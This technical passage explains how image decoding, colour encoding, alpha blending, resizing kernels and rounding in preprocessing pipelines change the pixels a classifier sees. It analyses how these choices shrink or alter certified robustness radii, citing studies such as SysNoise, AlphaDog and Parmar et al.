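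sRGB encodes light on a curve, loosely called gamma, that gives dark tones a larger share of the scale than a linear encoding would. An sRGB value of 128 corresponds to only 22% of the maximum light, or 55 on a linear scale from 0 to 255. A network trained on sRGB images therefore receives a much darker image if production feeds it linear values without applying the curve. Even when production applies the curve, the certified radius is smaller for the linear values, because the curve has a slope of 12.92 near black and enlarges perturbations there by that factor. A radius of 8/255 on sRGB values guarantees only 0.6/255 on linear ones.

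Scientific and medical images often have more than 256 levels. Software should divide a 16-bit value by 257 to convert it to 8 bits. Code that keeps only the lowest 8 bits turns 1,000 into 232 and 1,024 into 0. Dividing by 257 is also wrong if the file holds 12-bit readings, because the largest reading, 4,095, becomes 16 and the picture is almost black. libjpeg-turbo's 3.2 beta can decode an ordinary 8-bit JPEG to 12-bit values, and if the next step still divides by 255, white becomes 16 instead of 1.

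Converting a CT scan to 8-bit grey levels depends on a chosen range of readings, called a window. CT readings are in Hounsfield units, which put water at 0 and air at −1,000. A soft-tissue window might map −160 to 240 onto the 8-bit scale, and a lung window might map −1,350 to 150. A reading of 40 becomes 128 with the first and 236 with the second. A certificate that covers changes of 8 grey levels therefore covers changes of 12.5 Hounsfield units with the soft-tissue window and 47 with the lung window.

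### Transparency

PNG and several other formats can store a fourth number for each pixel, alpha, which gives its opacity from 0 to 1. A viewer blends the stored colour C with a background colour B:

displayed colour = αC + (1 − α)B.

If a pixel's colour value C is 200 and its opacity α is 0.3, it appears as 60 on a black background and 239 on a white one. Software that discards alpha returns 200. Verification and production code can therefore read very different values from the same pixel.

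*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) exploits this ambiguity with images whose stored colours form one picture but which display another when blended with a typical viewer's background. It tested 6,500 such images on 100 recognition systems, most of which discarded alpha and so classified the hidden picture. Two Google systems blended the image with a background instead. In a separate test, all 20 human participants identified the displayed picture. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) had already described the same weakness. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to video, where most players use a black background, and it succeeded against all seven models tested.

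The attacker needs no knowledge of the network, and making the network more robust does not help, because the hidden picture can be an ordinary photograph with a large and valid certificate. The certificate guarantees a stable label for the hidden picture, but a person who opens the file sees the displayed picture and judges the label by that.

The published image attack works with greyscale pictures and depends on the viewer's background colour. The two pictures must occupy separate brightness ranges, and Xia and Chen used this requirement to detect the attack. A system can remove the ambiguity by blending every incoming file with a fixed background and discarding the alpha channel. The flattened picture must then go to both the model and any human reviewer, because a reviewer who opens the original file may still see a different picture.

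## Why resizing functions give different pixels

After decoding the phone photograph, the pipeline has to shrink it from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224. Two libraries can do this with methods of the same name and still produce pixels that differ by tens of grey levels, because they differ in which source pixels they use and how they weight them.

### Resizing as a weighted average

Most resize functions process rows and columns separately, so a single row is enough to explain them. Let N be the scaling ratio, the source width divided by the target width, and number the pixels from 0. The centre of output pixel i falls at source position

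c = (i + 0.5)N − 0.5,

and the function computes

y[i] = Σⱼ w(|j − c|/b) x[j] / Σⱼ w(|j − c|/b),

where x[j] is source pixel j. The kernel w sets the weight of each source pixel according to its distance from c, and b stretches the kernel. Five kernels are common:

| Kernel | Weight at distance t | Source pixels per axis when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 for the nearest pixel, 0 for all others | 1 |
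| Bilinear | 1 − t, up to t = 1 | 2 |
| Bicubic | (a + 2)t³ − (a + 3)t² + 1 up to t = 1, then a(t³ − 5t² + 8t − 4) up to t = 2 | 4 |
| Lanczos | sinc(t) · sinc(t/3), up to t = 3 | 6 |
| Area | Equal for every source pixel that the output pixel covers | N |

Here sinc(t) means sin(πt)/(πt), and a is a negative constant that controls how strongly bicubic resizing sharpens edges.

Suppose a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. A function that halves its size by keeping every second pixel returns solid black or solid white, depending on which pixel it starts from. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the smaller picture reappears as a false pattern. Antialiasing prevents most of it by widening the kernel as the picture shrinks (b = N). A fixed-width kernel keeps b = 1 at any scaling ratio.

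Fixed-width bilinear resizing uses four source pixels for each output pixel, so on the phone photograph it ignores more than 98% of the picture, which attackers can exploit. Antialiased bilinear resizing of the same photograph uses more than 900 source pixels for each.

### Eight pixels reduced to two

Take a dark row with two thin bright lines:

10, 20, 200, 30, 20, 240, 40, 10.

Reducing it to two pixels gives N = 4, and the output centres fall at positions 1.5 and 5.5. Fixed-width bilinear resizing averages the two pixels nearest each centre, which gives (20 + 200)/2 = 110 and (240 + 40)/2 = 140.

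With antialiasing, the bilinear kernel extends four pixels in each direction. The first output is an average of the first six pixels, weighted 5, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which gives 2,040/28, or about 73. The same weights in reverse order give 86 for the second output.

In nearest-neighbour resizing, the centre of each output pixel lies halfway between two input pixels, so both are equally near. Pillow takes pixels 2 and 6. OpenCV's ordinary nearest mode multiplies the output index by the reduction factor N, here 4, and takes pixels 0 and 4.

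| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, Pillow's rule | 200 | 40 |
| Nearest, OpenCV's rule | 10 | 20 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 110 | 140 |
| Bilinear, antialiased | 73 | 86 |
| Area | 65 | 78 |
| Bicubic, fixed width, a = −0.5 | 121 | 156 |
| Bicubic, fixed width, a = −0.75 | 127 | 163 |

None of these results comes from a bug, but a certificate that covers changes of up to 8 grey levels from the antialiased bilinear result includes only one of the others, the area result, which is barely within that limit.

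### Smaller choices inside the function

Kernel width usually matters most, but functions with the same width can still return different pixels. The formula for c above follows the half-pixel convention, which treats pixels as small squares and lines up the outer borders of the source and resized images. The aligned-corners convention lines up the centres of the outermost pixels. In the example, it puts the outputs at positions 0 and 7, so fixed-width bilinear resizing returns 10 and 10. TensorFlow 1 used position iN by default, which gives 10 and 20. TensorFlow 2 switched to half-pixel centres in 2019. On the phone photograph, that switch moved every sampling point by 8.4 source pixels horizontally.

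The bicubic constant is −0.5 in Pillow and −0.75 in OpenCV. PyTorch uses −0.5 with antialiasing and −0.75 without it. In the example, the constant alone changes the second pixel by almost 8 levels before rounding.

Near the border, part of the kernel lies outside the image. The antialiased calculation above ignored that part and divided by the sum of the remaining weights. A function that repeats the edge pixel gets 65 for the first output instead of 73.

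Libraries also differ in whether they round between the horizontal and vertical passes. For bilinear resizing, whose weights are never negative, this early rounding changes the final pixel by at most one level. Bicubic and Lanczos kernels have some negative weights, so they can produce values outside the input range. When the sampling point is halfway between two pixels, bicubic resizing with a = −0.5 turns the values 0, 255, 255, 0 into 287. Code that stores 8-bit values clips this to 255, but floating-point code may pass 287 to the network, an input that a certificate for pixel values up to 255 does not cover.

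The target size can also mean different things. In torchvision, PyTorch's image library, a single number sets the length of the shorter side, while a pair sets both sides (PyTorch's *Resize* documentation). A target of 224 therefore turns the phone photograph into a picture of 298 by 224 pixels, which a later step usually crops. A target of (224, 224) squeezes the whole picture into a square.

### Library defaults in 2026

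*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) compared common libraries by shrinking a drawing of a circle from 128 to 16 pixels across. Pillow widened its kernels and produced a smooth outline, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch produced jagged ones with their default settings. Most of those defaults remain, but torchvision's has changed.

| Function | Default kernel | Antialiasing by default | Notable change |
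|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, `Image.resize` | Bicubic | Yes | Default was nearest before version 7.0 (2020) |
| OpenCV, `resize` | Bilinear | No | None |
| TensorFlow, `tf.image.resize` | Bilinear | No | Half-pixel centres since version 2.0 (2019) |
| PyTorch, `interpolate` | Nearest | No | None |
| torchvision, `Resize` | Bilinear | Yes | Off for tensors before version 0.17 (2024) |
| Hugging Face image processors | Set by each model | Yes | torchvision replaced Pillow as the standard backend in version 5 |

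For years, torchvision's `Resize` gave different results for the same photograph depending on whether it was stored as a Pillow image or a tensor, because the function always antialiased Pillow images but not tensors. An older version of PyTorch's *Resize* page warned that this could significantly affect a network's performance and advised developers to train and serve a model with the same input type. A team that verified a network on Pillow images and resized tensors in production would have had a mismatch even with identical resize code and library versions.

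TorchVision 0.10 added an antialiasing option to its functional interface in 2021. In February 2023, TorchVision developer NicolasHug (2023) added a warning for users who had not chosen a setting. Version 0.17 then turned antialiasing on by default in every transform that resizes, so upgrading from 0.16 changed the output for tensors in programs that relied on the default. Ports to other languages need not follow such changes. When hiyuh, a contributor to the .NET library TorchSharp, proposed adding the missing options, the proposal kept nearest-neighbour without antialiasing as the default so that existing programs would behave as before.

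Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads published models together with their preprocessing settings. Its older "slow" image processors used Pillow, and the "fast" ones use torchvision. A library warning, quoted by a user in the vLLM forum thread *What means “using a slow image processor”?*, said that fast processors would become the default in version 4.52, with "minor differences in outputs". Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced that only the fast variant would remain, but according to its *Image processors*, version 5.12 still offers Pillow for older models so that users can reproduce the original numbers exactly. If the user specifies neither, the library generally chooses torchvision when it is installed and Pillow when it is not, so the same script can produce different tensors on two computers.

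Four older model families, including Flava and SmolVLM, use Lanczos resizing. Torchvision long lacked Lanczos for tensors, so the torchvision backend in Transformers used bicubic instead. For video, a warning advised users who wanted full consistency with the original model to fall back to the image processor. But zucchini-nlp, a maintainer, acknowledged that users could not easily do this because video had no slow option.

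TorchVision 0.27 added Lanczos in May 2026, and its release notes describe the results as equivalent to Pillow's. *Use torchvision's native LANCZOS interpolation instead of PIL fallback* (NicolasHug, 2026) specifies that they match Pillow-SIMD, a faster variant, bit for bit. After a user found small differences from ordinary Pillow, NicolasHug traced them to the rounding of intermediate values. He expected models to be affected by a change of kernel or antialiasing, but not by these differences.

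Reorganizing code can also change the kernel by accident. Transformers' *Fix SmolVLM video processor resize using wrong interpolation after backend refactor* describes how developers renamed the setting that selects the kernel, but one function still used the old name. The function ignored the new setting without an error and used bilinear resizing instead of bicubic. Tensor values changed by about 0.36, which is about 46 grey levels on a tensor scaled to [−1, 1].

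### What resizing does to accuracy

*SysNoise* trained 26 ImageNet classifiers on images decoded and resized with NVIDIA's DALI library, then changed one part of the system at a time. For preprocessing, it tested four decoders (Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and DALI), 11 resize methods (six from Pillow and five from OpenCV) and a conversion from RGB to YUV and back with Huawei's software. The table shows how much accuracy five of the networks lost, in percentage points, with the worst resize method in brackets.

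| Network | Original accuracy | Decoding | Resizing | Colour conversion | 8-bit arithmetic | Pooling | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.95 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | 2.32 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 | 1.12 | – | 2.89 |
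| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 | 0.55 | – | 3.59 |

MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost the most accuracy. Larger networks of the same design generally lost less than smaller ones. The transformers ViT and Swin were more sensitive to colour conversion than the convolutional networks. For ResNet-50, the average and worst losses from decoding were both 0.98 points, which suggests that the loss came from switching away from DALI and hardly depended on which decoder replaced it.

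Only decoding, resizing and colour conversion change the tensor that enters the network, so only they affect whether the inclusion condition holds. Using 8-bit arithmetic or a different pooling setting changes the network itself, so a certificate for the original network covers neither change, however large its radius. The pooling setting decides whether a layer that summarizes small windows of values keeps an incomplete window at the border. For ResNet-50, changing this setting reduced accuracy more than changing the decoder or resizer did on average.

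Preprocessing accounted for even less of the drop in score in object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects. With all changes combined, one detector with a ResNet-50 backbone lost 10.67 points of mean average precision, the usual score for this task. When each change was tested alone, the worst resizer lowered the score by 3.15 points and changing the decoder lowered it by about 0.02. The pooling setting lowered it by 3.14 points, and a different method of enlarging arrays inside the network lowered it by 1.66. A difference in post-processing lowered it by 2.39, because some systems subtract one pixel when they calculate the edge of a box and others do not. In segmentation, which labels every pixel, no resizer lowered the score by more than 0.06 points, while the pooling setting lowered it by up to 4.65.

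A further experiment trained a separate ResNet-50 on images from each of six resizers and tested each version on all six. The final row shows a network trained on images from randomly chosen resizers. All figures are accuracy percentages.

| Trained on | Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | Pillow bicubic | OpenCV nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 76.5 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 74.1 |
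| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.3 | 72.8 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 76.3 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 76.2 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

Antialiasing mattered more than the choice between bilinear and bicubic. A network trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear filter lost less than 0.1 points on Pillow's bicubic images but 4.4 points on its nearest-neighbour ones. A network trained on the nearest-neighbour images lost only 1.1 points on the bilinear ones, so training on aliased images worked fairly well for smooth ones. The average loss of 0.75 points for ResNet-50 therefore depends on the resizer used in training.

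The network in the OpenCV bicubic row may have been trained on Pillow's bicubic pictures by mistake. It did better on those pictures than on OpenCV's, and all six of its scores are within 0.16 points of the Pillow bicubic network's.

Training on the random mixture kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six resizers. Adversarial training increased the losses from most types of mismatch, including decoding and resizing. In one comparison, it reduced the standard deviation of a ResNet-50's scores from 1.07 to 0.42 points, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 19.2 points. TENT, which adjusts a network during use to make its predictions more confident, increased ResNet-50's average resizing loss from 0.75 to 4.67 points. It would also invalidate a certificate for the original network, because it changes the network's parameters.

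### Resizing differences in certificate units

Accuracy does not reveal how far the tensors moved. Parmar and colleagues measured this with real photographs, as part of a study of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators. FID compares two sets of pictures. A neural network called Inception converts every picture into a vector of features, and the score is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

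where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in each set, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Identical sets score 0.

They shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels across with Pillow's bicubic function, and then shrank the same photographs with other functions. They also reported the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures pixel differences directly. If e is the root-mean-square difference between two pictures on the 0–1 scale, then

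PSNR = −20 log₁₀(e),

in decibels (dB), and a higher value means closer agreement. The l2 distance is e times the square root of the number of values, so for a 224 by 224 colour image

l2 distance = √150,528 × 10^(−PSNR/20) ≈ 388 × 10^(−PSNR/20).

A PSNR of 40 dB, which looks like near-perfect agreement, corresponds to a typical difference of 2.55 grey levels and an l2 distance of 3.9. The last column below applies this formula to the measured PSNRs, assuming they would be similar at 224 pixels.

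| Compared with Pillow bicubic | FID | PSNR | l2 distance at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 45.7 dB | 2.0 |
| TensorFlow bilinear, fixed width | 4.34 | 37.66 dB | 5.1 |
| PyTorch bilinear, fixed width | 4.36 | 37.66 dB | 5.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 7.43 | 35.16 dB | 6.8 |

For comparison, faces from the image generator StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against the real photographs when Pillow's bicubic function resized both sets. By this measure, switching to TensorFlow's resizer changed the real photographs by more than the difference between them and the generated faces. When TensorFlow resized only the generated faces, their score rose to 7.45. Parmar and colleagues also found that the choice of resizer could change which of several generators scored best.

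Certified radii are much smaller than most of these distances. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 but only 12% at 3.0. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, added a denoising network and reached 71% at 0.5 but only 13% at 3.0. The shrinkage rule subtracts the distance between the two tensors from the radius, so a typical switch from Pillow's bicubic function to a fixed-width one would reduce even a radius of 3.0 to zero. Switching between Pillow's bicubic and bilinear kernels would do the same to a radius of 2.0, although it barely affected accuracy in *SysNoise*.

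To keep the l2 distance between their outputs below 0.5, two resizers need a PSNR of at least 57.8 dB, which means a typical difference of at most a third of a grey level. Rounding alone nearly reaches that limit. If one program rounds the resized pixels to whole grey levels and another keeps the fractions, the typical difference is about 0.29 levels, or an l2 distance of 0.44. NicolasHug may well be right that differences this small do not affect models, but they can still use up most of a certified radius of 0.5.

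An l∞ certificate easily tolerates rounding, since no pixel moves by more than half a grey level. It is more vulnerable to a change of kernel, because a single pixel that moves too far breaks the inclusion condition. The difference images in *SysNoise* show that resizing changes pixels mainly at the edges and corners of objects. There, an output pixel can easily shift by more than 8 grey levels, as both output pixels did in the eight-pixel row.

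## How a perturbation bound changes when an image is downscaled

Even if production and verification use the same resize function, the certificate covers changes to the downscaled image, while an attacker edits the original. Resizing can shrink or enlarge that edit, depending on the kernel and the norm. Dividing the certified radius for the downscaled image by the gain of the resize step, which is the largest factor by which resizing can increase the norm of an edit, gives a certified radius for the original image.

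### Resizing as a matrix

Write one colour channel of the source picture as a matrix X. Most resize functions average rows and columns separately, so the small picture is

D = L·X·R,

where L holds the vertical weights and R the horizontal ones. *Adversarial RAW* (2022), a study of attacks on camera pipelines, uses this form. L and R depend only on the algorithm and the image sizes, as *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) points out, and not on what the picture shows. When fixed-width bilinear resizing reduces a row of eight pixels to two, the weights are

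0, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, 0.

If x lists all the source pixels in one column, the same operation is W·x, where W is a single matrix with one row for each output pixel. The weight that links source pixel (p, q) to output pixel (i, j) is L[i,p]·R[q,j].

An edit δ to the large image x changes the small image by W(x + δ) − Wx = Wδ, which doesn't depend on x. If G is the gain of W, then ‖Wδ‖ ≤ G‖δ‖, so a radius of r on the small image guarantees a radius of r/G on the large one. This holds only for edits that keep the image size, because adding even one row of pixels changes L and moves every vertical sampling point.

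Each norm has its own formula for G:

- In l∞, G is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W. If every source pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by ε times that sum.
- In l2, G is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value.
- In l0, G is the largest number of output pixels that any one source pixel contributes to.

In all three norms, the gain of W is the vertical gain multiplied by the horizontal gain, so a calculation on a single row of pixels is enough.

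### Negative weights and the l∞ gain

The weights for each output pixel add up to 1. If no weight is negative, their absolute values also add up to 1, so the l∞ gain is exactly 1. This holds for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and area resizing, with or without antialiasing, and at the borders if the function rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. An 8/255 certificate on the downscaled image then guarantees 8/255 on the original.

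Bicubic kernels have negative weights. When a fixed-width bicubic kernel samples at a fraction s of the way between two source pixels, its negative weights add up to a·s(1 − s), where a is the kernel's constant. The absolute weights therefore add up to

1 + 2|a|·s(1 − s),

which is largest midway between the pixels, at s = ½. With a = −0.5, the four weights there are −0.0625, 0.5625, 0.5625 and −0.0625, and the gain is 1.25 per axis. With a = −0.75 it is 1.375. In two dimensions these become 1.56 and 1.89. With half-pixel centres, any even scaling ratio puts every sampling point midway, so this worst case is common.

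An 8/255 certificate on the downscaled image therefore guarantees only 5 whole grey levels on the source image with a bicubic coefficient of a = −0.5, and 4 with OpenCV's −0.75. Antialiasing reduces the problem but does not remove it. At a scaling ratio of 4, Pillow's bicubic filter has a gain of 1.17 per axis and 1.37 overall, and its Lanczos filter has a gain of 1.37 per axis and 1.87 overall. For the bicubic filter, the absolute weights in the border rows have smaller sums, 1.09 and 1.14, so the interior rows determine the gain. Clipping the results to valid pixel values cannot increase these gains, because it never moves two values further apart.

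### From 896 to 224 pixels

Suppose a network has an l2 certificate of radius 0.5 on 224 by 224 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and production receives 896 by 896 images. The scaling ratio is 4.

Area resizing averages four source pixels along each axis, with a weight of ¼ each, so each row of L has length √(4 × 1/16) = ½. No two rows share a source pixel, so the spectral norm of L is also ½. The gain in two dimensions is ½ × ½ = ¼, and a radius of 0.5 on the small image becomes 0.5/¼ = 2.0 on the large image.

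Fixed-width bilinear resizing with half-pixel centres averages two pixels along each axis, each with a weight of ½. The Euclidean norm of these weights is √½ per axis, so the gain in two dimensions is ½ and the radius is 1.0. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel unchanged, so the gain is 1 and the radius is 0.5.

| Method, scaling ratio 4 | l∞ gain | l2 gain | l0 gain | l2 radius on the large image |
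|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bicubic, fixed width, a = −0.75 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Bicubic, fixed width, a = −0.5 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Area | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Bilinear, antialiased | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Bicubic, antialiased, a = −0.5 | 1.37 | 0.25 | 16 | 2.0 |

Antialiased bilinear resizing needs more care, because neighbouring outputs share source pixels. Away from the borders, the weights along one axis are 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 32. The spectral norm of any matrix is at most

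√(largest row sum × largest column sum),

using absolute values. Here each row adds up to 1 and each column to ¼, so the norm is at most ½, and brightening every pixel equally reaches that limit.

At the border, Pillow's weights become 5, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 28, as in the eight-pixel example. The weights of the third source pixel add up to 7/28 + 1/32 = 0.281. With this column sum, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.281 on the gain in two dimensions, and a radius of only 1.78. Computing the largest singular value directly gives a gain of 0.2507 and a radius of 1.99. The borders therefore reduce the radius only slightly, but a proof that left them out and gave a radius of exactly 2.0 would be wrong.

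The fixed-width bilinear result depends on sampling midway between pixels. Under TensorFlow 1's old convention, every sampling point at this ratio falls exactly on a source pixel, so the gain is 1. When a fixed-width bilinear function downscales the 4,000 by 3,000 phone photograph to 224 by 224, one horizontal sampling point falls exactly on source column 62, and some vertical points come within 1/56 of a pixel of a source row. The l2 gain is therefore 0.98, hardly better than nearest-neighbour, and the radius on the photograph is 0.51. Area resizing has a gain of 0.065 on the same photograph, which gives a radius of 7.7.

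### Comparing the change per pixel

Spread evenly over all values, an l2 change of 2.0 on the large image moves each value by 0.33 grey levels, the same as a change of 0.5 on the small image. This is because the large image has 2,408,448 values, 16 times as many as the small image's 150,528. A radius of 2.0 on the large image is therefore not four times as much robustness as 0.5 on the small one.

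Area resizing leaves the guarantee per value unchanged at 0.33 levels. Fixed-width bilinear resizing halves it to 0.16, and nearest-neighbour resizing reduces it to 0.08. Area resizing also preserves the guarantee for the phone photograph, where the large radius of 7.7 is still 0.33 levels per value.

An attacker can concentrate the change in a few values. On the large image, a radius of 2.0 is enough to change four values from black to white. If all four are averaged into the same output value, area resizing moves that value by only a quarter of the range, which the certificate covers.

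### Rounding to whole grey levels

The l2 gains above depend on the software keeping fractional pixel values after resizing. Many pipelines instead round the resized image to 8-bit values, which can undo the benefit of averaging.

If area resizing averages 16 source pixels whose values add up to 16q + 7, for some whole number q, the average is q + 0.4375, which rounds to q. Raising one source pixel by one level makes the average q + 0.5, which rounds to q + 1. A one-level change in the source has changed the output by one level, so the gain is at least 1 instead of ¼.

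It is also at most 1. Suppose an edit δ to the 16 pixels changes the rounded output by t levels:

- If t = 1, at least one source pixel changed by a whole level, so ‖δ‖ ≥ 1.
- If t is 2 or more, the unrounded average moved by at least t − 1, because rounding shifts each of the two averages by at most half a level. The average of 16 changes is at most ‖δ‖/4, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So ‖δ‖ ≥ 4(t − 1), which is at least t.

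Either way, a block's output changes by at most ‖δ‖. The blocks share no pixels, so the squared changes add up across the image, and the gain of the full resize is exactly 1. The argument works for any disjoint blocks of four or more pixels.

This worst case can occur in an ordinary picture. If the block sums are spread evenly over the 16 possible remainders, one block in 16 is one level below the threshold where its output rounds up, and another one in 16 has just reached it. An attacker can therefore change 18,816 of the 150,528 outputs by one level each by changing one source value per output by one level. The edit and its effect both have an l2 size of √18,816/255 = 0.54. With rounding, the certificate of 0.5 on the small image guarantees only 0.5 on the large one, not 2.0.

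Rounding matters less for larger radii. It can add at most one level to the change in each output value, or 1.52 in l2 over the whole small image. A radius of 3.0 on the small image therefore still guarantees a radius of 4 × (3.0 − 1.52) = 5.9 on the source.

For kernels without negative weights, rounding leaves the l∞ gain at 1. Raising every source pixel by e whole levels raises every rounded output by exactly e, and no edit of up to e levels can raise an output further. The same holds for lowering pixels. A team that relies on an l2 certificate should instead keep the fractional pixel values, in production as well as in verification.

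### Pixels that do not affect the output

The radius of the largest ball of edits that the gain can guarantee is r/G, but the certificate also covers many edits outside it. Any edit with Wδ = 0, however large, leaves the downscaled image unchanged. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gives the example of nearest-neighbour resizing from 4 by 4 pixels to 2 by 2, which ignores three-quarters of the source pixels. When an image is reduced from 896 to 224 pixels per side, nearest-neighbour resizing ignores 15 of every 16 pixels, and fixed-width bilinear resizing ignores 12. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies this unequal treatment of pixels as the root cause of attacks that hide one image inside another.

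Cropping removes every pixel outside the crop, so the network ignores perturbations there. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) describes a common procedure that resizes the image to the target size divided by 0.875 and then keeps the centre. For a 224-pixel network, the intermediate size is 256. A crop matrix consists of rows selected from the identity matrix. Its gain is 1 in every norm, so cropping does not change the radius for the pixels it keeps.

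On the phone photograph, resizing the shorter side to 256 and cropping to 224 keeps a central square of 2,625 by 2,625 source pixels, or 57% of the picture. An antialiased bicubic kernel also uses pixels up to about 18 pixels outside that square. An attacker can replace every pixel beyond that margin without changing the tensor. The label stays the same, so the certificate remains valid, but a person looking at the whole photograph might choose a different label.

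### Rescaling as a layer of the network

Dividing by the gain uses only one fact about the resize, so a verifier that receives W itself can often compute a better bound. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) proposed this for a cloud service. The service runs an encoder, a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Each client trains a small classifier on these vectors and certifies a radius around a given vector. The client then sends that radius to the server, which converts it into a radius on the image.

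The server finds the radius on the image by binary search. For each trial radius, it uses bound propagation to calculate how far the feature vector could move. If that distance is below the client's radius, the server tries a larger radius on the image, and otherwise a smaller one. When the client's image has the wrong size, the server rescales it with bilinear interpolation. Qu and colleagues write the rescaling as multiplication by a matrix W and add it to the encoder as an extra linear layer, so the final radius applies to the image that the client sent.

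Suppose the verifier has bounded a score by a linear function a·z of the small picture. Since z = Wx, this function equals (Wᵀa)·x, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. An l2 edit of size ρ to x can change it by at most ρ‖Wᵀa‖, which never exceeds ρG‖a‖ and may be much smaller. For example, G is 0.25 for antialiased bilinear resizing at a ratio of 4, but if a alternates in sign like a chessboard, ‖Wᵀa‖ is only about 0.08‖a‖, because the resize suppresses most of the fine detail that could influence such a function. With area resizing, the two bounds are always equal, because Wᵀ shrinks every a by exactly the same factor.

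Qu and colleagues measured the effect of image size by resizing CIFAR-10 images to three sizes and sending them to an encoder that takes 32 by 32 images. The last two columns below show their average l2 radii converted to grey levels per value.

| Size sent by the client | Radius, bound propagation | Radius, randomized smoothing | Levels per value, bound propagation | Levels per value, randomized smoothing |
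|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 32 by 32 | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 64 by 64 | 0.303 | 0.305 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The paper correctly attributes the larger radii to downscaling, which reduces the perturbation. But the radii grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of values in the image, so the protection per value hardly changes. The paper's linear layer also represents the resize without rounding, so the result would need a further argument to cover a server that stores the resized image in 8 bits.

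The calculation is even simpler for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, explains that multiplying the gains of successive steps gives a bound for the whole sequence. In l2, the certified radius is the margin between the two highest scores divided by √2 times that bound. For example, if the network has a gain of 1, ImageNet normalization a gain of 4.46 and area resizing a gain of ¼, the product is 1.12, so a margin of 1 gives a radius of 0.63 on the 896-pixel image.

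Brau and colleagues warn that such products are usually pessimistic, since the worst change for one step is rarely the worst for the next. A uniform change to the green channel is a worst case for both resizing and normalization, so the product is exact for those two steps and most of the overestimate comes from the network.

### Adding noise to the larger image

Cohen and colleagues argued that randomized smoothing can use a larger σ at higher resolution because a larger image remains recognizable under stronger noise. They were responding to the concern that the method might become less useful as images grow, since its radius does not depend explicitly on the number of pixels.

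The proof covers an image and its half-size version, where each small pixel is the average of a 2 by 2 block. A smoothed classifier for small images with noise of standard deviation σ can be turned into one for large images by adding noise of standard deviation 2σ, averaging each block and applying the original base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation to σ, so the base classifier receives the same distribution as before and gives the same votes, but the radius on the large image is twice as big.

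Area resizing from 896 to 224 pixels allows four times the noise and gives four times the radius, which matches its gain of ¼. The equivalence is exact only if the output pixels share no source pixels. With antialiased bilinear resizing, neighbouring output pixels share some of their noise, with a correlation of 0.26 along each axis, so a team using that kernel has to estimate the votes again with the actual resize function.

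This too is a change of scale, not a gain in protection per pixel. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) illustrates this with an experiment on images 32, 48 and 64 pixels across, with σ increased in proportion from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Dividing each l2 radius by the square root of the number of values in the image gave an l∞ radius, and the curves of accuracy against that radius were similar for all three sizes.

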